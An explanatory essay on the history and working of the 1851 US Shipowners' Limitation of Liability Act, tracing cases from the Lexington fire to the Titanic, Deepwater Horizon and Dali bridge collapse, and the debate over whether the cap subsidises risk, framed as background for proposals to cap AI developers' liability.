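# The 1851 Shipowners' Limitation of Liability Act and proposals to cap AI developers' liability

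## Why Congress limited shipowners' liability in 1851, and how the limit works

The Limitation of Liability Act, a United States statute of 3 March 1851, lets a shipowner who was not personally at fault limit what it owes after an accident to the value of the ship plus the earnings of the voyage. The Act is still in force. The owner of the *Dali*, the container ship that brought down a Baltimore bridge in March 2024, invoked it within a week. Legislators and scholars now debate whether to cap or remove the liability of companies that develop artificial intelligence, and the Act provides more than 170 years of experience with a liability cap.

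### What a shipowner owed before the limit

Before 1851, an American shipowner who carried goods for the public was a "common carrier" under the common law, the judge-made rules inherited from England. A common carrier was liable for lost cargo as an insurer would be, however careful it had been. The only exceptions were losses caused by an act of God or a public enemy, so an accidental fire on board could leave the owner owing the full value of the cargo. Collisions fell under the ordinary law of negligence, which makes employers pay for their employees' carelessness. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *The Main v. Williams* (1894), only the size of the loss and the owner's ability to pay limited what an owner could owe for a collision.

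Continental Europe was gentler. A French ordinance of 1681, the model for most later maritime codes, made owners answerable for what the ship's master did but discharged them once they gave up the ship and her freight. (Freight in maritime law means the price of carriage, not the cargo.)

England reached a similar rule through a series of statutes, the first two prompted by lawsuits. In 1733 a court held an owner liable for a cargo of bullion that the ship's master had stolen. London shipowners petitioned Parliament, complaining that the law left them "exposed to ruin" without any fault of theirs and that no other trading nation treated owners so. *British Concepts of Limitation of Liability* (Thomas, 1979) traces the acts that followed. An act of 1734 capped liability for theft by master or crew at the value of ship and freight. When robbers later plundered a ship on the Thames, the cap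 protected the owner only because a seaman had tipped off the robbers. The owners petitioned again, and an act of 1786 extended the cap to theft by outsiders and freed owners from all liability for fires on board. Parliament extended the cap to collisions in 1813, and to deaths and injuries in 1854.

Massachusetts adopted the substance of the 1734 act in 1818, and Maine copied the Massachusetts law in 1831. Congress did not act until a case over a steamboat fire reached the Supreme Court.

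### The *Lexington*

On the afternoon of 13 January 1840, the steamboat *Lexington* left New York for Stonington, Connecticut, carrying 150 bales of cotton. She caught fire that evening, and nearly everyone on board died. The crew had packed some of the bales around the steam chimney, within about a foot of its pine casing, although the boat had caught fire on her previous trip. The cotton began to burn at about half past seven, and nobody stopped the boat. The pilot turned her towards Long Island, but a wheel rope broke and the crew lost the steering. An act of Congress already required iron rods or chains instead of rope. The fire engine was in one part of the boat and its hose in another, behind the flames. The men carried water in two or three buckets, then in boxes they had emptied of coin.

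The boat sank with $18,000 in gold and silver belonging to the Merchants' Bank of Boston. The bank had entrusted the money to William Harnden, an express carrier who rented space for a crate on the company's steamers for $250 a month. Harnden's contract put the crate entirely at his own risk. The bank sued the steamboat company anyway, and in 1848 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of $22,224, roughly the value of the coin plus 6 per cent simple interest from the fire to the award.

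Justice Samuel Nelson's opinion restated the insurer rule in full but accepted that the company's contract with Harnden had displaced it. Nelson held the company liable because the stowage of the cotton and the state of the fire gear amounted to gross negligence, which the contract's general clause about risk did not, on a fair reading, cover. The case that set off the campaign for limited liability therefore involved an owner at fault. The Act that followed might not have protected the company, since the Act's fire clause excludes fires caused by the owner's own neglect.

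The general rule frightened shipowners, many of whom had apparently never understood it. Senator John Davis of Massachusetts told the Senate that owners had understood their liabilities only since a decision two or three years before. Accounts of the Act's origin differ. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Norwich Company v. Wright* (1871), counsel traced it to the *Henry Clay*, a nearly new packet ship that burned at a New York wharf with perhaps half a million dollars of cargo. The cargo's owners then sued. In both 1860 and 1894, the Court itself traced the Act to the *Lexington* fire, though both fires may have contributed.

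### What Congress wanted

The Senate debate was mostly about competition with British shipping. Counsel quoted the speeches at length in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Moore v. American Transportation Company* (1860). Hannibal Hamlin of Maine, who managed the bill, said it "places our commercial marine upon the same basis as that of England". Senator Davis argued that American and British ships competed side by side and that the United States should not give its rival a large advantage.

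Joseph Underwood of Kentucky made the sharpest objection. Speaking for western farmers, who sent goods by ship but owned no ships, he predicted that the bill would reduce their security without reducing the cost of freight. Limited liability moves a loss from the shipowner to whoever suffered it.

He and his allies won a concession when the Senate excluded canal boats, barges, lighters and vessels "used in rivers or inland navigation" from the bill. James Pearce of Maryland had pointed out that the argument for matching Britain did not apply to inland waters. The Supreme Court later narrowed the exclusion in *Moore*, holding that the Great Lakes were not inland navigation. The present statute drops the exclusion and covers vessels on lakes and rivers, including canal boats and barges.

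Later courts and writers say the Act also aimed to draw money into ships that their owners could not supervise. Stevenson's *The Limitation of Liability Act and DIVE BOAT Act's Impacts* describes people with capital who held back from investing in ships because they could not monitor a captain and crew at sea and might owe unlimited damages for what the crew did. The evidence for this aim is mixed. The Court said in 1860 that Congress meant to promote shipbuilding, and the preamble to the English act of 1734 mentions merchants discouraged from "adventuring their fortunes" as shipowners. But none of the senators whom counsel quoted in *Moore* argued from the owner's inability to supervise. That reasoning fits the Act's text, which protects only owners who did not share in the fault, better than it fits the recorded speeches.

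### What the statute provides

The U.S. Congress titled the statute *An Act to limit the Liability of Ship-Owners, and for other Purposes*. It is short, and four of its seven sections contain the main provisions.

Under Section 1, an owner owes nothing for cargo that burns on board unless the owner's own "design or neglect" caused the fire. This is a liability shield, which removes liability entirely instead of capping it. The owner and shipper can agree to different terms.

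Section 3 caps an owner's liability at the value of its interest in the ship "and her freight then pending", so a half-owner is liable for at most half the combined value of the ship and that freight. The cap covers theft and loss of cargo, collision damage, and "any act, matter, or thing" that happens "without the privity or knowledge" of the owner.

Under section 4, if that sum is too small to pay every claimant in full, the claimants share it in proportion to their losses. If the limitation fund is *F*, total losses are *L*, and one claimant has lost *c*, that claimant receives *F* × *c* ÷ *L*. The owner can instead transfer the ship and freight to a trustee for the claimants, an option borrowed from the continental tradition, and the transfer ends all claims against the owner.

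Section 6 keeps the master and crew fully liable for their own negligence or fraud, even if the master owns part of the ship. This usually does little for victims, since few sailors could pay for a lost cargo.

Congress did not specify in section 3 when to value the ship. A valuable steamer can become worthless within hours, so the limit on the owner's liability depended largely on the valuation date.

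### When to value the ship, and who keeps the insurance

Litigation over one collision settled both points, though it took twenty years. On the night of 18 April 1866, the steamboat *City of Norwich*, travelling at twelve knots on Long Island Sound, struck a schooner, which sank with its cargo. Water rushing into the steamboat drove the fire out of its furnaces onto the woodwork, and it burned and sank in about twenty fathoms. Salvors later raised the steamboat, and its owner had it repaired.

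In *Norwich Company v. Wright*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act covered collisions and that Congress had adopted the continental measure of liability. English law limited liability to the value of the ship and freight before the collision, while continental law let the owner surrender whatever remained afterwards. The Court added that a total loss would seem to discharge the owner entirely. This is an odd reading of a bill whose sponsors had talked so much about matching England, but the text gave it some support, because the trustee procedure in section 4 derives from continental law and an owner can only surrender what still exists.

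The phrase "after the collision" did not settle exactly when to value the ship, and the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court. In *The City of Norwich* (1886), the Court chose the end of the voyage. Justice Joseph Bradley reasoned that Section 4 pools all losses "on the same voyage", so the voyage is the unit for limiting liability. An owner earns freight, if at all, only when the voyage ends, and only then can it know what there is to surrender. If the ship sinks, the voyage ends there, and the limit is the ship's value on the seabed. Later salvage and repair do not raise that limit.

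The steamboat was worth $70,000 just before the collision. It was worth $25,000 once it had been raised and brought to New York, but raising it had cost $22,500, so the appraiser valued the sunken wreck at $2,500. None of the $600 in pending freight had been earned. Claims came to nearly $150,000. The fund therefore paid less than two cents on the dollar, while the English measure would have paid about forty-seven.

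The owner had also collected $49,283.07 in fire insurance, and the claimants wanted that money in the fund. Bradley refused. He read the statute's phrase for the owner's "interest" in the ship to mean its share of ownership, whereas insurance is a separate contract that the owner pays for out of its general funds. He answered the complaint that the owner had recovered its loss while its victims got almost nothing by saying that the victims could have bought insurance too, and that Congress, not the Court, decided whether limited liability was good policy. Four justices dissented in an opinion printed after the Court's companion case, *The Great Western*, and treated the insurance money as the main question. Under Bradley's reading, which prevailed, an owner can be fully insured for the loss of its ship even if the fund for claimants is empty.

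### How an owner claims the limit today

The limit applies only if the owner asks for it. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises Congress, describes the procedure in *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851*.

1. The owner files a petition in a federal court within six months of receiving a written claim. It may ask the court to limit its liability, to exonerate it completely, or both. It deposits the value of its interest in the ship and the pending freight, or gives security for that amount.
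2. All other lawsuits against the owner over the accident stop. The court notifies the claimants and sets a deadline at least thirty days away, and they must bring their claims into this one proceeding. They can contest the petition, and they can demand an appraisal if they think the owner has undervalued the ship.
3. The claimants try to prove that negligence or an unseaworthy vessel caused the accident. If they cannot, the owner owes nothing and the limit never comes up.
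4. If they can, the burden moves to the owner, which must prove that the fault lay outside its privity or knowledge.
5. An owner that succeeds pays only the fund, which the court divides in proportion to the claims. An owner that fails loses the limit, and the claimants may go back to their own suits for full damages.

Most disputes are over the fourth step. "Privity or knowledge" roughly means complicity in the fault, though courts have called the phrase "somewhat elusive". An owner must choose a competent master and crew and fix defects that reasonable diligence would reveal, but it need not take every possible precaution. A navigational error by an otherwise competent crew normally does not count against the owner.

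A company knows things only through people, so the courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. They look to people "sufficiently high on the corporate ladder", particularly an executive, manager or superintendent whose authority covers the part of the business where the loss arose. A fleet manager's carelessness therefore counts as the company's own, but a deckhand's does not. For deaths and injuries on certain vessels, Congress has also attributed to the owner what the master knew at or before the start of the voyage.

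Two cases that the Congressional Research Service compares show when a shipowner keeps the limit and when it loses it. In *Omega Protein*, a fishing vessel hit an oil platform because the captain kept no proper lookout and misused the radar. The owner had no protocol for using the anti-collision alarm and had not made sure that the captain knew everything the radar could do. It still kept the limit, because the captain had a spotless record and his errors were mistakes of navigation. In *Hercules Carriers*, a cargo ship struck the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Tampa Bay, Florida, and thirty-five people died. The owner lost the limit because some of its crew lacked valid licences for their posts and the company had an unwritten policy of disobeying certain maritime regulations.

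Owners fail at this step more often than not. Courts granted limitation in 14 of 57 cases between 1961 and 1976 and in 17 of 37 between 1982 and 1996, according to Maritime Law Association counts that Stevenson cites.

### A worked example

Suppose a ship worth $10 million causes a collision that does $5 million of property damage to each of ten claimants, $50 million in all. The freight for the voyage is $500,000, payable on arrival. The claimants prove that the crew was negligent.

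| What happens | Limitation fund | Each claimant receives |
|---|---|---|
| The ship reaches port damaged, worth $6 million, and earns her freight | $6.5 million | $650,000 (13%) |
| The ship sinks, the wreck is worthless and she earns no freight | $0 | $0 |
| The owner cannot disprove privity or knowledge | No limit | $5 million, if the owner can pay |

The claimants' losses are the same in every row. The first two rows differ only in what happened to the ship that did the damage, and the worse its condition afterward, the less the claimants get. Under the older English rule, which used the ship's value before the collision, the fund would have been about $10.5 million whether or not the ship sank. If the claims had been for death or injury, a minimum that Congress added in 1935 for seagoing ships could have put some money in the empty fund. Here, an owner that insured the ship for $10 million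 collects that sum when the ship sinks and owes the ten claimants nothing.

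## The limit in four disasters, from the Titanic to the Baltimore bridge

After each of the four disasters, the shipowner asked a US court to limit its liability to a small fraction of the harm. All four owners paid at least several times that limit. A court granted the limit to only one of them, in a decree that the claimants had agreed to in return for a settlement.

### The *Titanic* (1912)

The *Titanic* struck an iceberg on her first voyage, late on 14 April 1912, and sank in about two miles of water. *Liability and Salvage* (Zekala 2012) puts the number of dead at 1,523. Nothing of the ship remained except fourteen lifeboats, which other ships brought to New York. In October 1912 her owner, a British company known as the White Star Line, petitioned the federal court in New York to exonerate it or, failing that, to limit its liability.

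White Star Line's petition put the limitation fund at $91,805.54:

| Part of the fund | Value |
|---|---|
| Fourteen lifeboats and their equipment | $4,520.00 |
| Freight on the cargo | $2,073.13 |
| Fares that passengers had paid in advance | $85,212.41 |

The passengers' own fares therefore made up nearly 93 per cent of the money offered to the victims. The company expected to owe even less, presumably because most of the passengers never reached their destination. By its figures, those who did had paid only $2,650.91 of the fares. The court's commissioner disagreed and valued the fund slightly higher, at $97,772.12.

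By April 1913 claimants had filed 651 claims for $16,604,731.63, and 15 late claims added $320,956.73. By early 1914 newspapers were citing a figure of about $13 million. The fund would have paid roughly half a cent on each dollar of the claims on file.

The Titanic's British owner wanted American law to apply because British law would have cost it far more. Britain had switched from basing the limit on the ship's value to basing it on tonnage, at £15 a ton for loss of life and £8 a ton for loss of property, so the limit was the same whether the ship floated or sank. *Titanic Case on Today* (New York Times, 1914) put the British limit at about $3 million and the American one at about $90,000. In either country, the company would owe full damages if it was itself at fault.

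Two claimants argued that the Act did not apply. William Mellor, a British subject, argued that American law did not govern events on a British ship on the high seas. Harry Anderson, an American, added that nobody had shown the court what English law was. The trial court agreed with both, and the appeals court then referred three questions to the Supreme Court. It asked whether a foreign owner could use the American procedure if nobody had proved the foreign law, whether the owner could use it if the foreign law was known to set a different limit, and, if so, which country's limit applied.

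In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oceanic Steam Navigation Co. v. Mellor* (1914), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered yes to the first two questions and chose the American limit on the third. Holmes accepted that Congress does not regulate the conduct of a British ship on the high seas. But he reasoned that Congress can limit how much an American court awards, and that the Act does so for anyone who sues in one. He saw "no absurdity" in each country applying its own limit, even to the same shipwreck. Justice Joseph McKenna thought foreign law should set the amount.

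Holmes let the petition go ahead but did not decide whether the White Star Line qualified for the limit. The company had alleged but not yet proved that the loss happened without its privity or knowledge, meaning its own involvement in the fault. Judge Julius Mayer tried that question in nine days of hearings in June and July 1915. The claimants attacked the ship's construction as well as its navigation, which made sense because a court might have treated bad navigation as the crew's fault alone.

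The two sides settled before Mayer ruled. The White Star Line agreed to pay $664,000, about a tenth of it to British claimants, according to a cable from New York printed in December 1915 in a New Zealand newspaper, the Dominion (*The Titanic Disaster*). A committee of the claimants' lawyers had by then cut the claims to about $2.5 million. It struck out extravagant sums and tried to give similar cases the same amount, according to a press report of January 1916, *Titanic Claimants Accept $664,000*. The settlement paid a little over a quarter of what the committee thought reasonable. One of the claimants' lawyers, A. Leonard Brougham, said he would not recommend it to his clients because he expected better terms after Mayer's ruling, but his name appears among the lawyers who consented to the decree in July 1916.

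The *Final Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (1916) does not mention the $664,000 and refers only to a compromise dated 20 December 1915. The figure comes from the press reports and later accounts that repeat it. The claimants had agreed to all the decree's terms in exchange for the settlement. Under those terms, Mayer decreed that the White Star Line was not liable "to any extent" and that the loss had occurred without its privity or knowledge. He also returned the $117,101.35 that remained of the fund it had deposited. *The Infamous "Titanic" Law and the Key Bridge Collapse* (Patel, 2025) lists the case among those in which owners established a lack of privity or knowledge, but no judge decided that point on the evidence.

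The $664,000 settlement gives a rough idea of how the two sides rated their chances. Claimants could hope for about $2.5 million between them if they defeated the limit, but would share only the fund, worth about $120,000 with interest, if it held. The settlement is about what they should have accepted if they put their chance of defeating the limit at a little under one in four. This estimate ignores legal costs and the risk that Mayer would clear the company altogether, so the limit probably explains much of the discount but not all of it.

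### The *Morro Castle* (1934)

The next disaster led Congress to change the statute. The liner *Morro Castle* burned off the New Jersey coast on 8 September 1934, and counts of the dead range from 124 to 135. Her owner, the Ward Line, asked a court to limit its total liability for deaths, injuries and lost property to $20,000. That would have been about $150 for each person who died, even if nothing had gone to injury or property claims.

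After a public outcry, Congress set a minimum for death and injury claims in August 1935 and clarified it in June 1936. *Amendments Limiting Liability of Shipowners*, a law journal article of the time, describes the change. If the ordinary fund cannot pay all the claims in full, the court calculates the share that would go to deaths and injuries. If that share is less than $60 per ton of the ship, the owner must raise it to $60 per ton, and the extra money goes only to the injured and the families of the dead. People who lost property still share whatever the ship is worth. For the *Titanic*, at 46,328 gross tons, the minimum would have been about $2.8 million, close to the British limit that its owner had gone to New York to avoid.

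The floor is now $420 a ton. Haycraft's *The Continued Vitality of the Shipowner's Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* gives the example of the cargo ship *El Faro*, which sank in a hurricane in 2015 with all 33 of her crew. The ship was worth nothing and her pending freight was $2 million. The tonnage floor added $13 million. But the floor applies only to seagoing vessels, not to boats that work on rivers and lakes. The statute also excludes pleasure yachts, tugs, tankers, fishing vessels and barges, even at sea.

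The *Morro Castle* claimants also used a criminal case to put pressure on the owner. Federal prosecutors tried the Ward Line, its executive vice president and two of the ship's officers, and the court fined the company $10,000. The claimants then argued that a company convicted over the disaster could neither limit its liability nor escape it. Judge Hulbert wrote in *Petition of AGWI Nav. Co* (1940) that this argument led to the settlement. TIME's *Transport* reported about 80 suits over passenger deaths, 30 over crew deaths and 225 over injuries. According to US Deadly Events' *1934 — Sep 8, SS Morro Castle Ship Fire*, the claimants had asked for $13.5 million and accepted $890,000 in 1937. The settlement was less than 7% of their claim, but more than forty times what the owner had offered to put in the fund.

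### The *Deepwater Horizon* (2010)

The *Deepwater Horizon* was a drilling rig, but it floated and moved under its own power, so the law treated it as a vessel. On 20 April 2010 it was working on a well for the oil company BP off Louisiana when the well blew out. The explosion and fire killed eleven crew members, the rig sank, and oil ran into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

The rig was worth about $650 million on the morning of the accident. About three weeks after it sank, its owner, Transocean, petitioned to limit its liability to $26,764,083, about 4 per cent of that value. The figure included the daily hire BP owed for the rig, which counts as pending freight.

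Judge Carl Barbier heard the petition in 2013, in the trial that also decided who had caused the blowout. He put 30 per cent of the fault on Transocean and refused the limit. As Haycraft recounts, Barbier found that the drill crew had not diverted the blowout overboard, that the crew had not maintained the blowout preventer (the valve assembly on the seabed meant to seal the well), and that the captain had not triggered the emergency disconnection from the well. An owner can keep the limit when such errors are its employees' alone, but Transocean lost it because Barbier also found that its management had contributed to them.

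Winning the right to limit its liability would have protected Transocean from only some claims. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the federal law on oil spills, sets its own limits, and Witherington's *The Bridge is Falling* explains that claims under it fall outside the 1851 Act. A cap on compensation also doesn't reduce criminal fines. Transocean agreed to pay $1.4 billion in criminal and civil fines. The Maritime Executive's *Victims' Families Settle on the Eve of the Dali Civil Trial* (2026) presents that deal as the result of losing on the limit, but Transocean made it before Barbier ruled. The $1.4 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much the limit would have saved the company.

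### The *Dali* (2024)

The *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore early on 26 March 2024 and hit a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge fell, killing six construction workers, and the wreckage closed the port. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, traced the blackout to a loose signal wire and concluded that the disaster was preventable.

The *Dali* stayed afloat, so the fund was not empty. On 1 April 2024 her owner, Grace Ocean, and her manager, Synergy Marine, petitioned to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. Estimates of the claims later passed $5 billion. The fund would have paid less than a cent on the dollar. Judge James Bredar planned to try the case without a jury in two stages, deciding first whether the companies could limit their liability and then what each claimant should get.

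The biggest claimants settled before the first stage began. In October 2024 the companies paid the federal government $102 million for cleanup and the emergency response, more than twice the limit they were still asking for. The limit would not have applied to all of this money, because some of the government's claims came under the Oil Pollution Act.

ACE American Insurance, which had insured the bridge, settled next. It had paid Maryland the policy's full $350 million within weeks of the collapse, and in April 2026 it told the court that the companies had agreed to pay it the same amount. The headline of The Maritime Executive's article, *Insurer Pays Out $350M to Dali's Owner/Operator Before Trial Starts*, reverses the payer and the recipient.

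Maryland's own claim, for the bridge, lost tolls, environmental harm and wider economic losses, was the largest. On 12 May 2026 the Maryland Office of the Attorney General announced a final settlement of $2.25 billion, about 51 times the limit (*Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026). The office said it had examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and concluded that it could not recover more from them. Witherington puts the insurance presumably available for a ship like the *Dali* at $3.1 billion. On these figures, the size of the settlement depended far more on the insurance than on the value of the ship. The state kept its claims against the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, which the safety board had also found at fault.

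In late May the last of the six workers' families settled too, on undisclosed terms. That left 11 of the original 54 claims. On 30 May, two days before the trial on the limit was due to start, the companies asked Bredar to halt the case, and on 1 June he postponed the trial indefinitely. The Maritime Executive reported in *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026) that he was openly frustrated after more than two years of litigation over whether the companies could limit their liability.

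The city and county of Baltimore agreed to the delay because of a criminal case, a reason familiar from the *Morro Castle* case. Federal prosecutors had charged Synergy and one of its superintendents with crimes over the running of the ship and over false information given to investigators. The city and county argued that a conviction would "conclusively demonstrate" that the companies could not use the Act. This may be easier to show for Synergy than for Grace Ocean, the ship's owner, and any conviction is some way off. Synergy pleaded not guilty in July, and the criminal trial will begin in October 2027, according to *Key Bridge collapse* (2026), a report by the Baltimore radio station WCBM.

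On 25 August 2026 Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims, not under the 1851 Act but under the rule from *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision. Under *Robins*, someone who loses only money because of careless damage to another person's property generally cannot recover it. In that case, a dry dock had carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, which kept the ship out of service for two weeks. The people who had hired the ship sued for their lost profits and failed because they did not own the ship.

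Few of the businesses hurt by the collapse owned any part of the bridge. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) lists longshoremen, energy and sugar companies, a publisher and several insurers among those who lost. *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* (The Maritime Executive) adds a shipping line whose vessels could not reach their loading berth. The surviving claims involve damage to the claimant's own property. Baltimore can still sue over a 72-inch water main under the river, the county can try to prove that it owns the shoreline and waterways where debris landed, and four cargo claims continue.

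*Robins* was harsher than the limit for the businesses that lost. It leaves them nothing, even if the owner had privity or knowledge, whereas the 1851 Act would have given them at least a small share of a fund.

The companies have also sued Hyundai over the ship's design and construction. A federal court in Pennsylvania ruled on 3 August that the case should be heard elsewhere, as The Maritime Executive reported in *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*. In late October the companies asked an appeals court to revive the case, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*. Bredar has not yet decided whether the companies can limit their own liability.

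### Limits sought and sums paid

| Disaster | Limit sought | Sum paid | Paid ÷ limit | What the court decided on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* | $91,805.54 | $664,000 | 7 | Granted by consent, after the settlement |
| *Morro Castle* | $20,000 | $890,000 | 45 | Nothing, because the parties settled |
| *Deepwater Horizon* | $26.8 million | $1.4 billion in fines, not counting private settlements | Not comparable | Refused |
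| *Dali* | $43.7 million | About $2.7 billion in the three settlements with published amounts | 62 | Nothing yet |

No judge in these cases held unwilling claimants to the limit. The limit mainly gave owners leverage in settlement talks. When an owner petitions to limit its liability, every claimant has a reason to settle for less, because those who refuse may end up sharing a fund worth almost nothing.

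That threat is only as strong as the owner's chance of proving that it was not itself at fault. The *Titanic*'s owner had a plausible case and settled for less than a quarter of the British limit. The Ward Line, which had been criminally convicted, paid 45 times what it had offered, though the claimants still got a small part of what they had asked for. By the time the *Dali*'s owner and manager began their final negotiations, federal investigators had called the accident preventable, and the companies had far more insurance than the ship was worth. The $43.7 million limit then had little bearing on the settlement amount.

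## Is the limit a subsidy to risk? The criticism and the defence since the 1950s

Settlements gave the victims of the four disasters more than the tiny limitation funds would have, but critics also object to the limit's effect before an accident. They argue that an owner that expects to pay for only a small part of a disaster has too little reason to prevent one.

### The argument in numbers

An owner deciding whether to buy a precaution compares the price with the liability it expects to avoid. Victims bear any harm above the limit, so preventing that harm saves the owner nothing. The owner will therefore refuse some precautions that it would have bought if it were liable for all the harm.

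Suppose a precaution costs $100,000 a voyage and cuts the chance of a $500 million disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That reduction of 0.0005 saves society 0.0005 × $500 million = $250,000 in expected harm, but saves an owner with a $10 million limit only 0.0005 × $10 million = $5,000 in expected liability. The precaution therefore leaves society $150,000 better off and the owner $95,000 worse off. The owner would break even only if it owed $200 million after a disaster.

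The owner also risks its own ship, so it has some reason to take care. But if the disaster would destroy $50 million of the ship's value, the precaution saves the owner another $25,000, and its total saving is still far below $100,000. If the hull is fully insured, the owner does not bear even that loss directly.

Critics call the limit a subsidy even though the government hands over no money. As the magazine *Sea History* (2022) explains, relief from liability should lower the industry's insurance premiums at the expense of the people its ships harm. *The Maritime Law Association's Proposed Statute on Shipowners' Limitation of Liability* (Martucci, 1978) cites an early objection about incentives, from Justice Stanley Matthews's 1886 dissent in the *City of Norwich* case. Matthews objected that the Court's reading of the Act rewarded the destruction of property and removed one of the owners'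 main motives for care.

### When the owner faces more than the limit

The example assumes that the owner always keeps the limit, and owners often lose it. Let *q* be the chance that a court refuses the limit and the owner then pays in full. The precaution now saves the owner

0.0005 × [*q* × $500 million + (1 − *q*) × $10 million]

which exceeds $100,000 once *q* passes about 39 per cent. An owner that knowingly skipped such a cheap precaution would struggle to show that only its crew was at fault, so *q* might well be higher than that.

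Whether an owner can limit its liability depends largely on the kind of precaution at issue. *Recent Developments in Limitation of Liability* (Letulle, 2001) describes two rulings with opposite outcomes. In February 1999 the merchant ship *Saudi Riyadh* collided with an American destroyer off Virginia. The merchant ship's third mate had tried to call the destroyer on the wrong radio channel, and the ship never slowed down. The court put 65 per cent of the fault on the *Saudi Riyadh* but let its owner limit liability, because the owner had taken care to hire a qualified crew. The *Merchant Patriot* lost power in 1997 after a defective pipe burst and flooded its engine room. Its owner said that it had not known about the defect and had a management system that should have found it. The court refused the limit because a proper inquiry would have revealed the defect.

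The Act therefore leaves owners with a strong reason to maintain their ships but a weaker one to guard against mistakes by qualified sailors. The critics have in mind owners like the one in *Omega Protein*, which kept the limit even though it had no protocol for using its anti-collision alarm.

Losing the limit matters only if the owner can pay. A company with $50 million in assets and insurance saves at most $25,000 by buying the precaution, even if it is certain to lose the limit. Martucci noted that owners were increasingly putting each ship in its own company. If the ship sinks, such a company has little left except its insurance. It is judgment-proof against a large disaster with or without the Act, so repeal alone would do little to make it more careful. In *Reforming the Limitation Act*, Adams (2026) opposes outright repeal, partly because the United States depends on global shipping.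 Adams proposes instead that foreign ships in American waters carry insurance tied to their size and maintenance.

Since insurers pay most claims, they could in principle restore the incentive by charging careless owners more. But according to Sea History, most marine policies cover no more than the owner owes after the limit applies. Harm above the limit then affects the premium only to the extent that the insurer expects the owner to lose the limit.

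### The critics and the $50 lifeboat

The best-known modern critics were Grant Gilmore and Charles Black, whose treatise *The Law of Admiralty* (1957) was used to train a generation of American maritime lawyers. They wrote that the Act had needed a general overhaul for 75 years. Congress had passed it before the corporation became the standard form of business and before shipowners could buy modern liability insurance, and they saw signs that it was becoming economically obsolete. They also thought that "privity or knowledge", the test for losing the limit, had no fixed meaning and that judges could interpret it as they liked.

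In the 1975 second edition of their book, Gilmore and Black predicted that one more great disaster with a limitation fund of $50 would bring down the whole system of limitation. They expected the chapter on limitation in any third edition to be of historical interest only. Haycraft, who quotes the passage, observes that shipowners still file dozens of limitation petitions every year.

The $50 refers to the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground between Land's End and the Scilly Isles on 18 March 1967 with about 120,000 tons of crude oil aboard. The oil fouled the coasts of England and France, and the clean-up cost the two governments more than $16 million. That September the tanker's owner, the Barracuda Tanker Corporation, and charterer, Union Oil, petitioned a New York court to limit their liability to $50, the value of a salvaged lifeboat.

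Stevenson writes that the owner succeeded, but the court had accepted the $50 only as an interim valuation. In 1969 an appeals court also let the British, French and Guernsey governments pursue Union Oil outside the limit over its part in the ship's design and enlargement (Judge Bonsal, *In the Matter of the Complaint of Barracuda Tanker Corporation*, 1969). By then the British government had a better way to put pressure on the owner. It had seized a sister ship, the *Lake Palourde*, when she put into Singapore for some wire rope, and had made the owner post a bond to get her back.

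Barracuda settled in November 1969 for $7.2 million, against the $22 million that Britain and France had sought, according to a newspaper report that Senator Edmund Muskie put in the Congressional Record (*Oil Pollution Settlement*, 1969). The settlement, £3 million in British money, was also well above the English limit of about £1.75 million given in *Ships that Changed the Law* (Rares, 2017). So although the American formula could produce a fund as small as $50, the British and French governments did not have to share it. The disaster led to a new international convention in 1969 that made tanker owners liable for oil pollution, but it did not change the 1851 Act.

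Judges were often as hostile to the limit as the scholars. In 1954 Justice Hugo Black, writing for four dissenting members of the Supreme Court, pointed out that when later Congresses wanted to help shipping, they used public money, not "subsidies paid by injured persons". In 1959 Judge Learned Hand doubted whether the Act's original motives still applied. *The Limitation Fund and Its Distribution* (Biezup and Abeel, 1979) describes how courts looked for ways to enlarge the fund or get around it.

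An appeals court did something similar in a case from Guam. In 1985 the tour boat *Kadena de Amor* exploded while two workmen were painting her. One died, and the other, James Ignacio, suffered burns over 90 per cent of his body. His medical bills had already reached $250,000 when he made his claim. The wrecked boat fetched at most $3,000, and her owner asked to pay no more than that. The statute was unclear whether the six-month deadline for such a petition restarted with each new claim. Judge Alex Kozinski (1989), in *In the Matter of Esta Later Charters, Inc*, found both readings equally plausible and chose the one that defeated the owner. He called the Act "oddly out of place in the modern economy" because owners could now protect themselves by forming companies and buying insurance. He invited Congress to look at it again.

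Congress came closest to repeal in 2010. Members of the House introduced a bill to repeal the Act's core provisions while oil was still leaking from the *Deepwater Horizon*'s well. The House passed it, but it never left committee in the Senate. Haycraft suggests that repeal fails because owners rarely win the limit in the famous cases, and the outrage fades by the time the victims settle. After the *Dali* accident, two House members proposed a narrower bill, which would have raised the limit for foreign ships to as much as ten times the value of ship and cargo (Escobar and Nolan 2024, *Foreign-Flagged Vessels Beware*).

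### The case for keeping a limit

Defenders of the limit argue that trade needs it, and few claim that it is fair to the victim. Thomas quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who said that limitation "is not a matter of justice" but a rule of public policy, justified by convenience.

Their oldest argument is parity with other trading nations, which also limit shipowners' liability. Patrick Bonner, a lawyer whom Stevenson cites, warned in 2011 that repeal would set American law apart from theirs and push shipping business towards countries that protect owners more. Parity is a good reason to have some limit, but it does little to justify basing it on the value of the wreck, since English law did not do so even in 1851.

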